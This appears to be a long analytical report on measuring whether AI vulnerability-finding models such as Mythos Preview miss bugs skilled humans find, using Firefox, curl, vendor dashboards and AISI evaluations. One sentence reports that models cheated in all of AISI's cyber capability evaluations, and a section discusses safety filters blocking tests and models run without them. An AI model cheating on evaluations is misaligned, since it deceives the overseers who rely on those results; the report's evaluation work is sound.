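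The difference between those figures is large. Suppose overlap means the share of all the distinct bugs that both tools found. At 25%, they had about 16 vulnerabilities in common, and BigSleep missed 21 of Fuzzilli's 37. At 60%, they would have had about 31 in common, and BigSleep would have missed only six. The Lincoln–Petersen total would fall from about 104 to 54. (The 60% comes from a longer period, so applying it to these counts is only an illustration.)

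On either figure, there were some vulnerabilities that only one of the tools could find, and Groß recommends using both. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) found a similar gap between a model and CrossHair, a tool that works out mathematically which inputs would make a program fail, though the totals were much further apart. On 11 web applications, the model found 1,824 reproducible bugs and CrossHair found 221, but the model missed a third of the bugs CrossHair found. Most of the missed bugs involved unusual input values that are easy to overlook when reading code.

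Neither study measured what people can find by reading code. Whether Fuzzilli's bugs count against BigSleep depends on whether the human baseline includes fuzzers. If it does, as it would in a realistic audit of Firefox, then a person could use Fuzzilli to find the same bugs. But Google runs Fuzzilli on far more machines than a human auditor's budget would normally cover. BigSleep's result is also weak evidence about Mythos, which is a different system and would have a different budget. Groß didn't compare the cost per bug, because Google hadn't tuned either tool to be cheap.

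### The closest trial with people

No published audit from 2026 appears to have had skilled people and a leading model search the same frozen source code separately, with sealed results. The study by Yu and colleagues is the closest in design. They recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs by experience, and gave each person eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use the coding agent Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other had no AI.

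Access to AI helped a great deal on average, but the group that had it missed some weaknesses that the unaided group found. The group with AI found 104 distinct weaknesses, and the unaided group found 62. They had 46 in common, so the unaided group found 16 that nobody with AI did. Eleven of those 16 were of high or critical severity.

Yu and colleagues also ran the AI agent alone for eight hours. It made 22 findings and scored 76 points, compared with an average of about 27 for the unaided people. As in Lin and colleagues' test of ARTEMIS, the agent does much worse when compared with the whole unaided group. The full list of 128 findings includes eight that none of the 40 people made, so these must be the agent's. The agent therefore shared at most 14 findings with the unaided group and missed at least 48 of that group's 62, a recall of at most 23%.

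These misses show that this agent, in one eight-hour run, did not find every vulnerability a skilled human could find, but they are weak evidence about Mythos Preview. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a different model, and its single run was short compared with the 160 hours of human work. One failure in a penetration test can also cause many misses. The agent never got into the internal part of the network, so it had no chance to find anything there. In a source-code audit, it could have read every file from the start.

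The study also shows how much a human baseline can depend on a few people. Half of the 20 unaided participants made two findings or fewer, and only three found anything on the internal network. Yet one unaided participant had the highest score of all 40 participants. If that person had not taken part, the baseline might have been noticeably weaker.

### What a convincing trial would cost

At $100 an hour, each side in the worked example has a budget of $100,000. If the two sides together submit 150 reports and two judges spend two hours each on every report, judging adds $60,000. The whole trial costs about $260,000.

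It would yield only 40 human finds, though. If the model missed none, supporting a recall of at least 90% would take 29 finds, while 95% would take 59 and 99% would take 299. The cost depends mainly on how much human work each bug takes, and there are several rough guides:

| Cost of each human find | 29 finds | 59 finds | 299 finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 (the worked example) | $73,000 | $150,000 | $750,000 |
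| $20,000 (prize money per valid issue in the Ethereum contest) | $580,000 | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| $160,000 (bugs in a Chrome attack) | $4.6 million | $9.4 million | $48 million |

The last figure comes from *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), on the website of the security company XBOW. Dolan-Gavitt says that before language models, four people would have needed six to nine months to build a complete attack on Chrome. That is about $480,000 of work at $100 an hour. XBOW's own attack used three bugs. The figure is too high for a test that only involves finding bugs, because it includes the work of exploiting them. The unaided people in Yu and colleagues' study needed only 2.6 hours per distinct finding, but they worked on a small test network, which is much easier than a browser.

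The Ethereum contest is probably the best guide to costs for a heavily reviewed program. At its cost per find, 299 finds would cost $12 million, including an equal budget for the model but not the cost of judging. That is a lot for a research project, but only about an eighth of the credits Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing.

Spending more money on a single program may not turn up enough bugs. As more people join, they increasingly find the same ones, and one version may not contain 299 that people can find. In the worked example, testers would need about eight programs of similar size. Testing several programs would also keep the result from depending on the peculiarities of one codebase.

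Even a model with a true recall of 99% would miss about three of the 299 bugs on average, so testers should expect a precise estimate of recall and a few misses to study, rather than a perfect score.

It could be much cheaper to refute the claim that a model can find every bug a skilled person could. A model with a recall of 75% would have a 94% chance of missing at least one of the first ten bugs that people found. Those ten bugs would cost about $200,000 at the Ethereum rate.

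## What people find after the model has searched

A cheaper way to look for vulnerabilities a model missed is to let it search first. The developers fix what it finds, then record every vulnerability that people report afterwards. They don't have to hire anyone to search, because outside researchers already send in reports for money or credit. Firefox has been well suited to this test since April, when Mozilla fixed the bugs that Mythos Preview had found.

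This test can reveal bugs the model missed, but it can't measure recall, which is the share of human-findable bugs that the model found. Once the developers have fixed the bugs the model found, outsiders can no longer find them, so nobody learns how many they would have found. Suppose outsiders later report ten bugs that the model missed. The model's recall is 50% if they would also have found ten of the fixed bugs, and 99% if they would have found 990.

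### Four questions about each later find

Before counting a later find against the model, testers need to answer four questions:

1. Was the bug in the version that the model searched, and was it in scope?
2. Had the model already reported it?
3. Did the finder use AI?
4. Does the model find it if testers repeat the search on the original budget?

Developers can usually tell from the code's change history when a bug was introduced. Outsiders can sometimes tell from Firefox's Extended Support Release (ESR), an older version that Mozilla keeps supplying with security fixes. ESR 115 dates from 2023 and ESR 140 from 2025. If Mozilla fixes a bug in both one of these versions and the current Firefox, the bug was almost certainly in the code that the model searched in 2026. A bug missing from the older versions could still have been introduced before the search.

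Some security fixes address problems outside the code, which no search of the source code could find. *Firefox 158.0.1 is out with important security fixes* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that the October release blocked eight certificates from the company eMudhra because someone had compromised their private keys. Anyone with the keys could have impersonated any website.

The second question matters because fixes can take months, and in that time an outsider can report a bug that the model has already found. Mozilla numbers bugs in the order people file them. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), from 13 October, lists a high-severity flaw with a lower number than both flaws in Vulners' *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 151.0.3*, from 2 June. Somebody must therefore have filed the October flaw more than four months before its fix.

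If the person who found the bug used AI, the bug is weaker evidence about human skill, because it shows what a person and an AI can find together. The fourth question helps distinguish bad luck from inability, but it is also the easiest to abuse.

### Outside reports since April

People kept finding bugs in Firefox after the April search. In May, Mozilla mentioned a "significant uptick" in outside reports over the previous few months. When Firefox 151 came out on 19 May, Mozilla (2026) credited 28 flaws to individual finders, who seem to be mostly outsiders. It rated four of the flaws high, 11 moderate and 13 low. Some finders had probably reported their flaws before the April search ended.

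Only eight of the 28 descriptions mention a memory error. Of the rest, five describe spoofing flaws, which let an attacker mislead users about what they are looking at, and three describe ways around the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. Such flaws often cause no crash. Mozilla's harness requires a reproducible failure, and Mozilla doesn't say whether the April search looked for flaws of this kind.

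One of the three same-origin flaws plausibly counts as one the model missed. Payatu's *Bypass of Bypass in Mozilla Firefox* describes it as the third vulnerability with the same root cause, in the same component, in about a year and a half. A searcher who studied the earlier fixes would have had good reason to look there again. However, Mozilla rated the flaw low severity, and someone would have to check whether the component was in scope.

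Outsiders were still finding severe bugs months later. In July, Mozilla credited them with finding several high-severity flaws in Firefox 153. The first 20 flaws listed for Firefox 158 in October were all high-severity. Mozilla found nine of them, Amy Burnett of OpenAI found six and other people found five. Burnett's six may be among the 81 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found, but the advisory doesn't mention AI.

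Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) credits Mozilla with finding both flaws in that release, but the finder could have been an engineer, a fuzzer or a model. Any bugs that Mozilla's engineers find by reading code the model has already searched would be useful evidence, but the credits don't show which bugs those are.

Totals are even less informative. Firefox 159 had 167 security patches (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), so Firefox still had many bugs in October, but the total doesn't show who found them or whether they were there in April.

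### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) runs Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack up-to-date software on stage for prize money. The Berlin event began on 14 May, just over three weeks after Mozilla announced the results of its search, so it could have been a good check on what the model had missed.

ZDI received close to 100 entries for the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest in the last 72 hours of registration and turned researchers away for the first time in 19 years, according to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026). One rejected researcher, known as ggwhyp, had a full attack chain for Firefox on Windows, a series of bugs that together lead from a web page to control of programs outside the browser. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that ggwhyp demonstrated it by making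 Firefox open the calculator. After the rejection, ggwhyp reported the flaws to Mozilla.

Mozilla confirmed to Security Point Break that Firefox 150.0.3, released on 12 May, fixed them. Mozilla credits ggwhyp with reporting four of the five high-severity flaws fixed in that release. Three of the four are in the JavaScript engine, and the other is a sandbox escape in the feature that backs up user profiles. Mozilla also fixed three of the four in ESR 140, so those three were almost certainly in the code in April. Two of those three also affected ESR 115, according to AhnLab's *Mozilla Product Security Update Advisory*. It is not known whether ggwhyp used AI.

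The fifth flaw is in the code that runs WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs on web pages. Mozilla credits OpenAI's Preparedness team and Bill Demirkapi. Another contestant, Ben Koo, had built a Pwn2Own entry around the same flaw. Koo writes in kiddo-pwn's *FFFFirefox* that it "interestingly survived" April's 423 fixes. The last-minute fix in Firefox 150.0.3 stopped Koo's exploit from working on the current version.

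This flaw is one of the better candidates for a bug that the model's search missed. It is in how Firefox compiles code that handles WebAssembly arrays. One bug that Mozilla published from its own search is in how Firefox compiles code for structs, a closely related data type, so the search had probably covered nearby code. But neither Koo nor Mozilla says whether AI helped to find the array flaw, and OpenAI's team has access to very capable models.

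In *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, ZDI's Childs (2026) reports no successful attack on Firefox during the contest's last two days. Nguyen Thanh Dat of Viettel Cyber Security couldn't get a Firefox exploit working in the time allowed on the second day, and Childs lists no Firefox attempt on the third. But Mozilla had fixed five severe flaws two days before the contest opened, and Childs told Security Point Break that the fix for ggwhyp's bug had knocked out other Firefox entries. The contest's results alone therefore don't show that the April search had left little to find.

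Childs also said that "advanced researchers are still finding bugs missed by AI code reviews." If those researchers worked without AI, that would be strong evidence against the claim that a model can find every bug a skilled human could. But Childs attributed the surge in entries to researchers who used AI both to find bugs and to write them up, and didn't say which reviews had missed which bugs.

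### Public exploits and real attacks

A flaw that criminals or spies had used since April would be especially relevant, because Holley's argument is about attackers who can pay for months of expert work. The clearest warning of such a flaw came on 14 July, when Mozilla fixed two critical flaws in Firefox 152.0.6. Exploit code for both was already public, but Mozilla knew of no attacks. *Mozilla Firefox Zero-day Vulnerabilities Exploited in Attacks (CVE-2026-15718 & CVE-2026-15719)*, from Qualys, repeats Mozilla's statement in its text, despite its headline.

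Atsushi Sada, apparently an outsider, found one of the two. It affects site isolation, which keeps different websites in separate processes. Mozilla also fixed it in ESR 115 and ESR 140, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-15719*, so it was almost certainly there in April. Christian Holler of Mozilla found the other, which also affected ESR 140, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-15718*. Holler helped write Mozilla's account of the AI search, so he may have used a model to find it.

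The company Nebula Security published another exploit, which used a Firefox flaw as the first step in taking over an Android device, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026). This was a research demonstration, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaw.

| Later find | Fixed | Was the bug there in April? |
|---|---|---|
| Three of ggwhyp's flaws | 12 May | Almost certainly, because it was also in ESR 140 |
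| ggwhyp's fourth flaw | 12 May | Probably, because Firefox 150 had it |
| WebAssembly flaw (OpenAI's team, Koo) | 12 May | Probably, because Koo's exploit targeted Firefox 150 |
| Nebula's flaw | 2 June | Unclear, because the exploit targets Firefox 151 |
| Sada's flaw | 14 July | Almost certainly, because it was also in ESR 115 |

None of these is a confirmed miss by the model. Mozilla's advisories don't state whether the finder used AI, whether the April search covered the relevant files, or whether a second search would find the bug. Mozilla could check its own logs to see whether the April search covered those files.

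Mozilla also knew of no attacks using ggwhyp's flaws. Such statements are weak evidence that attackers have found nothing the model missed, because they cover only particular bugs and a careful attacker may go unnoticed for years.

### The scan of curl

The second example is curl, a much smaller program that transfers data over networks and has more than 20 billion installations. Stenberg, its lead developer, says it has about 176,000 lines of C code, which people have fuzzed and audited for years. AI tools, mainly from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities, and AISLE says it found five of them.

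Stenberg was supposed to get access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the scan and sent him a report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives about behaviour described in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

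Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But Stenberg acknowledged that those tools had already removed the easier bugs, and that Mythos might do better on other code. Stenberg was much more favourable about AI tools in general, and rated them significantly better than any traditional code analyser.

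The AI tools had found only familiar kinds of error in curl. This fits Holley's converse claim that people could have found every bug the model found, but doesn't prove it, because people can overlook a familiar kind of error indefinitely.

One low-severity flaw could mean that Mythos missed a lot or that curl had little left to find. Later reports help show which. More suspected problems arrived while Stenberg was still drafting the post. Stenberg (2026) then announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl 8.23.0 would fix 22 vulnerabilities on 14 October. The project had brought the release forward by a few weeks because it rated one of them high, a rating it had given to only two other published vulnerabilities since 2021.

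So curl had many more vulnerabilities in October than the May scan had found. Some may have been in code written after May, and AI tools may have found others. If a person found the severe one unaided, and the May version contained it, the scan missed a bug that a skilled human could find. That would refute the every-bug reading for that scan, but it would be weaker evidence of what Mythos could do with a larger budget. Stenberg didn't know what the scan had cost, so nobody could repeat it on the original budget without asking the person who ran it.

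Future finds may be even harder to interpret. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl joined a free Anthropic scanning service in late October and got its first message on 5 November. As far as he knows, Anthropic doesn't officially say which model the service uses or how often it rescans. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which model had searched the code before someone else found a bug.

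### How many people are looking

The number of bugs people find later depends on how hard they search as well as on how many bugs remain. Suppose the model leaves 20 bugs that people could find, and each has a 5% chance of being found in the next six months. The expected number of finds is one, and there is a 36% chance that people find none. If people search ten times as hard, each bug's chance rises to about 40% and the expected number of finds rises to eight, even though the model missed the same 20 bugs.

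Reports can also increase because searchers have better tools. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a flood of high-quality reports to curl that began around March 2026, after the project had closed its bug bounty. People were sending better reports without the prospect of payment, and AI is the likely reason. A rise in Firefox reports after April is therefore poor evidence that Mozilla's search was unusually incomplete.

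As more people use AI, bugs found by humans alone also become rarer, and those bugs are the most direct evidence on whether a model can find everything a skilled human could. Mozilla could ask everyone who reports a bug whether they used AI and for which steps. It couldn't check every answer, but even rough answers would be more useful than just the name credited in an advisory. Testers could also ask researchers for dated notes on bugs they found before they started using AI.

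Firefox's code also changes quickly. Braun and Kerschbaumer write that it moved to a faster release cycle in September. In October and November, Mozilla published advisories for a new major version every two weeks. Firefox had reached version 161 by late November, so a growing share of its bugs may be in code that didn't exist in April. Mozilla planned in May to scan changes as they arrive. That would give the model a chance to find new bugs as well, but testers would have to record the model and budget used for each scan.

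### Giving the model a fair chance

Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that a later find counts against the model only if it had a fair chance to find the bug. In May, Mozilla's scans still covered mainly selected parts of the code. If nobody gave the model the relevant file, the miss reflects that choice rather than the model's ability. The miss still matters to Firefox's users, because attackers could exploit the bug.

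When testers rerun the model to see whether it could have found a bug it missed, they should keep to the original budget. If the budget were open-ended, any miss could be blamed on too little searching. They should also use the same model, harness and version of the code, and give no hint about where the bug is. They don't need to repeat the whole search. Mozilla's harness runs separate jobs for separate files, so they could repeat the original number of jobs on the relevant file and a few others, without telling the model why they chose those files.

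Even if the model finds the bug in a later search, its original search missed it. If a person found the bug unaided, the every-bug reading is therefore false for the original search. But the later success shows that the model can sometimes find such a bug, so the original miss is weaker evidence against the category and difficulty readings.

A repeat search that fails is informative mainly when there are several bugs to find. If the model has a 30% chance of finding a bug in each search, it will miss that bug twice in a row about half the time. But if people later find ten bugs of one kind, and the model has an independent 30% chance of finding each in a repeat, it will miss all ten only about 3% of the time, so ten failures would suggest that the model is weak at finding that kind of bug.

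Testers should repeat the search with the original model, because a newer model's training data may include the fix. For ggwhyp's flaws, that means running Mythos Preview on the code as it was before 12 May.

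## What vendor and partner reports leave out

Nobody outside Mozilla could repeat its search properly, because Mozilla hasn't published which files the model searched, how many jobs it ran or what they cost. Other companies that report on AI bug hunting often leave out the same details and mainly publish a list of the bugs the model found.

### Why a list of finds can't reveal misses

To calculate a model's recall, readers need both the number of bugs it found and the number that existed, but a list of finds gives only the first. Mozilla announced that Mythos Preview had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. That would be 97% of the total if Firefox contained 280 at the time, but only 10% if it contained 2,710. A longer list wouldn't help, since 1,000 finds could come from code with 1,005 bugs or 10,000.

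Some reports give the number of places a model searched, but not the number of bugs there were to find, which is needed to calculate recall. Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program, in about 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and a few more serious ones. Nobody knows how many of the other entry points led to a bug, so 595 out of 7,000 isn't the model's recall.

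A list of bugs that a model has found shows some of the kinds it can find. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) lists flaws that its models found in open-source software, including a login bypass in the chat program Rocket.Chat, a permission flaw in Gitea, and many memory errors. But a kind of bug may be missing from the list because the code doesn't contain it, the search didn't cover it, or the model can't find it.

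The flaws a model finds can also show which code it searched. It was unclear whether the Mythos audit of wolfSSL had covered the certificate code, where another AI system found two flaws. The dashboard lists two certificate-checking flaws in wolfSSL, and Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with at least one of them. The audit therefore probably reached some of that code, which makes it more likely that the model examined the code containing the other system's two flaws and missed them.

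### What readers need and seldom get

A report should state which version of the code and which files the model searched. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the model missed a bug that someone reports later. It should also give total spending and the number of runs, because readers can mistake the effect of a bigger budget for a better model.

Readers also need to know how the company chose its examples. In April, Carlini and colleagues could describe fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities they had found, because developers hadn't yet fixed the rest. They also concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify and the team knows them well. Both limits are sensible, but they favour bugs that developers fix quickly and a tool can confirm.

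Mozilla chose its twelve published reports to cover a range of browser components, so they may not cover the range of vulnerability types. Five involve the program using memory after releasing it. None is a spoofing flaw or a same-origin policy bypass, although outsiders were credited with finding both kinds in May. The twelve reports also can't show how hard the typical bug was to find. Even if only 14 of the 271 bugs were subtle, Mozilla could have filled the list with subtle ones. If it had drawn twelve at random and all had been subtle, readers could be 95% confident that at least 78% of the 271 were.

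Vendor and partner reports rarely compare models with people, and the comparisons they include may not cover missed bugs. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them high or critical severity, and its team considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic gives no figure for either rate. Those figures wouldn't measure missed bugs anyway, because a tester can report very few false positives and still overlook most of the bugs.

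The most useful detail would be a list of vulnerabilities the model is known to have missed. When outsiders report a vulnerability to a software company, the company can check whether its model had already searched that code, but companies seldom publish the results.

### Counting the bugs in Firefox 150

Readers who tried to check Mozilla's 271 against its public advisories could get several different totals:

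| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 271 | Vulnerabilities that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150 |
| 316 | All bugs in the three grouped entries for internal finds (154, 55 and 107) |
| 3 | The grouped entries themselves |
| 3 | Separate entries that credit Anthropic |

The grouped entries also include bugs that Mozilla found by other methods. If all 271 are in those entries, those methods found 45 of the 316. The three entries that credit Anthropic are for bugs that its researchers had sent to Mozilla a couple of months earlier, and those bugs aren't part of the 271.

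A reader could conclude that Anthropic found three bugs by searching the Firefox advisories for its name, or credit its model with 316 by adding up the grouped entries. Comparing Firefox with other browsers is also hard, because Mozilla says some browser makers don't create CVEs for bugs they find themselves. None of these totals includes bugs the model missed.

### Anthropic's running totals

Anthropic's dashboard shows how much a count can depend on the stage at which somebody takes it. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

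| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

There are 60 times as many candidates as known fixes. Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 to developers without the outside review, and warns that these may contain false positives. The figures cover all Claude models, so readers can't tell how many of the findings came from Mythos Preview.

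Duplicates can also inflate totals. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November, mainly because the company discovered that many reported findings were duplicates of its own. Counting CVEs doesn't solve this, since at least four findings on the dashboard have two CVE numbers each.

Nearly five months into the project, Garrity, who works for the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, found that the dashboard listed 421 fixed findings but the ledger behind it showed only 202. Findings whose details Anthropic hadn't yet made public may explain some of the difference, but readers couldn't confirm that.

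### False positives and severity

According to the dashboard, 94.2% of the findings outside firms reviewed were true positives. That figure includes real bugs the developers already knew about and ones they are unlikely to fix. Suppose 94 out of 100 findings are true positives, but 20 of them duplicate known bugs and another 15 involve threats the developers don't try to guard against. Then only 59 are new and likely to be fixed. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate is only one proxy for impact and that the number of patches is more reliable, though patches take longer to appear.

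A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produced, before anyone has checked it. The 94.2% also can't be applied to the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings rated critical or high, so the reviewed findings aren't a random sample.

Garrity doubts the high rate because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). But Anthropic may withdraw an entry just to replace it with an edited one, so a withdrawal doesn't always mean the finding was false.

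Anthropic had outsiders check severity as well. In April, its contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave the same rating as the model for 89% of them, and a rating within one level for 98%. But by late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for only 62.4%. Garrity later looked at findings that both Claude and the software's developers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the developers.

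These figures show that a count of "high-severity" bugs depends heavily on who rates them. They cover different sets of bugs, so they don't show that the model got worse at judging severity. If a test covers only bugs above a certain severity, the same judges should rate the bugs that people find and those the model finds.

### Making secret findings checkable

Companies have a good reason to withhold details of unfixed bugs, since attackers could use them. So in April, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of some of their undisclosed findings and promised to reveal each finding within 135 days of reporting it to the developers. Anthropic has since expanded this into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

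Each hash covers a document that identifies the software, the exact version, the location of the bug and the steps to reproduce it, among other details. Anthropic says it never removes a hash from the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding.

The dates are less reliable, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash first appeared online. An outsider can be sure that a finding existed by a certain day only if somebody independent had saved a copy of the ledger by then.

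Anthropic was slow to disclose findings at first. In June, Garrity reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline undisclosed and that 168 more would reach it within 30 days. Anthropic has since disclosed many more findings.

In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, takes the hashes as a sign of confidence because he sees them as preregistered claims that will hurt Anthropic's credibility if it can't back them up. That is a fair argument that the bugs exist, but the hashes don't show which bugs Anthropic's models missed, because Anthropic can hash only what the models found.

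The ledger could still help to identify misses. If an outsider reports a bug that Anthropic's model had already found, Anthropic can later use a hash to prove that the model found it first. Garrity counted 18 revealed findings that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and a hash published before such a fix would show that the model hadn't missed the bug. But a bug's absence from the ledger doesn't yet show that the model missed it, because the ledger covers at most a fifth of the candidates. If Anthropic hashed every candidate at the end of each search, along with the list of files searched, outsiders could eventually use the ledger to check for misses.

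### Invitations and interests

Few outsiders can get access to the model to test it themselves instead of relying on these reports. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5, its successor, was also available only by invitation, through Project Glasswing.

The organisations with access also have their own interests. Some received free credits and may want to keep their access, and a software company benefits when customers believe its products have become safer. Wiblin notes that companies with inside information seem to behave as if Anthropic's claims are true, and suggests this could be because of nondisclosure agreements, because they want to stay on good terms with Anthropic, or because the claims are true. Wiblin offers no evidence that a contract has kept anyone quiet.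 Partners could settle this by saying whether they are free to publish vulnerabilities the model missed and whether Anthropic reviews their posts first.

Many of the critics, including VulnCheck, AISLE and Semgrep, also have a commercial interest. A test by any of them would be more convincing if both sides agreed on the rules beforehand.

### When safeguards block the test

AI companies add filters to their public models to stop criminals from using them for hacking, but these filters can also block legitimate tests. In AnonVul's larger-budget test, described in *Discovery or Memorization?*, the provider's filters blocked all 20 attempts with GPT-6 Astra and one of the 20 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

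The researchers sensibly left Astra's success rate blank. If they had counted its blocked attempts as failures, Astra, one of the strongest models available, would have scored 0%, the same as four older or weaker models. The overall success rate of 5% does include the blocked attempts, and would be 5.8% without them.

When a filter blocks an attempt to find a bug, the result doesn't show whether the underlying model could have found it. The block still matters to a defender who can buy only the filtered version, because that version won't find the bug. Testers should therefore report blocked attempts separately and state whether their claim is about the model or the product.

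A filter that interferes only sometimes would be harder to deal with. If it stops the model mainly when the model is close to a working attack, the model could appear to miss the most dangerous bugs. Testers would notice this only if their logs recorded every refusal.

Some testers can avoid the filters. Anthropic's verification programme lets approved security professionals use its models without certain safeguards, and iTnews reports that Mythos 5 doesn't have the filters built into Fable 5, its public counterpart. Weaker models can be easier to test. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, reports that the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 didn't prevent it from attempting cyberattacks in tests. Public evidence may therefore be scarcest for the strongest models, which are the most likely to find every vulnerability a skilled human could.

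### Schneier's criticism and the partners' case

In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie criticized the evidence for Mythos Preview in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security. They wrote that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They found the 89% agreement on severity impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic hadn't published how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong.

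Schneier and Lie also argue that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and popular open-source projects. They expect Mythos to be weaker on medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. They give no measurements, but if they are right, the Glasswing partners' reports mostly cover the software on which the model does best. A model could then match people on Firefox and still miss bugs in hospital equipment that a specialist would find.

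They call for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic researchers. An independent audit would help most in testing the claim, because performance figures can include missed vulnerabilities only if someone has looked for them.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) complains that Anthropic withholds details and just says "trust us", and states that Mythos isn't better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. The second claim goes too far, as Chris Drake pointed out in a comment on the post, because nobody can be sure of it without the unpublished data.

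Partners can reasonably reply that they know things outsiders don't. Mozilla's engineers understand Firefox's code and have judged the work of elite researchers for years. Engineers who have to fix a bug also have good reason to check whether it is real. According to Mozilla, one such bug in a well-defended program would have been a "red-alert" in 2025. Mozilla also published a sample of the bug reports months earlier than usual so others could judge their quality.

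This is good evidence that Mythos Preview found many real bugs, some of them difficult, but much weaker evidence that it found every bug people can find. Mozilla's engineers see outsiders' bug reports, so they might notice if people kept finding a kind of bug that the model missed. Holley's statement may partly reflect that experience, but Mozilla hasn't published a comparison.

### What the AI Security Institute tested

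The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more independent, and because it is a trusted partner, developers can switch off their filters for its tests. AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%.

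AISI also built two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" represents a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" represents an industrial control system. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
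|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

AISI's reports include many details that companies leave out, such as the number of attempts, the token limits and the failures. But AISI was testing whether a model can carry out an attack, which requires only one way in. If a simulated network has 50 weaknesses and the model uses five of them to take control, it gets full marks without reporting the other 45, which could be misses from a defender's point of view.

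Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model can find a weakness and then fail to exploit it, or get lost in the network. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so AISI couldn't tell how good it was at attacking industrial systems. AISI's post also gives average scores for each level of difficulty rather than results for each challenge, so readers can't check whether people solved any challenges that the model never did.

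The tasks are also short compared with the work of an elite researcher. AISI uses a set of smaller tasks to estimate the length of task that models can complete reliably. It timed human experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more every time. An attacker who spends six months on one bug works about 1,000 hours, more than 80 times the length of the longest task. The model's perfect score on those six tasks doesn't show whether it could find such a bug.

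AISI has since tested other models, including Kimi K3, which it evaluated jointly with CAISI in July. That evaluation included ExploitBench, which measures exploitation rather than discovery. Also in July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a recovered flag may not even show that the model found the intended weakness.

In April, AISI said it would also track how well AI finds vulnerabilities in real systems. By late October, it had not announced on its blog any audit of a real system that counted the vulnerabilities AI missed. The closest was a case study in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in AISI's own research platform.

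### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a report should state for readers to use it as evidence about the claim. It also shows whether Mozilla's two posts about Firefox and Microsoft's first report on MDASH state each item.

| What to report | Mozilla | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| **Code:** version, files searched, kinds of bug in scope | Names Firefox but doesn't list the files | Names a test driver and two Windows components |
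| **System:** exact model and harness | An early version of Mythos Preview; describes the harness | Generally available models; describes the harness |
| **Budget:** runs (including blocked ones), computing costs, human hours | Not given | Not given |
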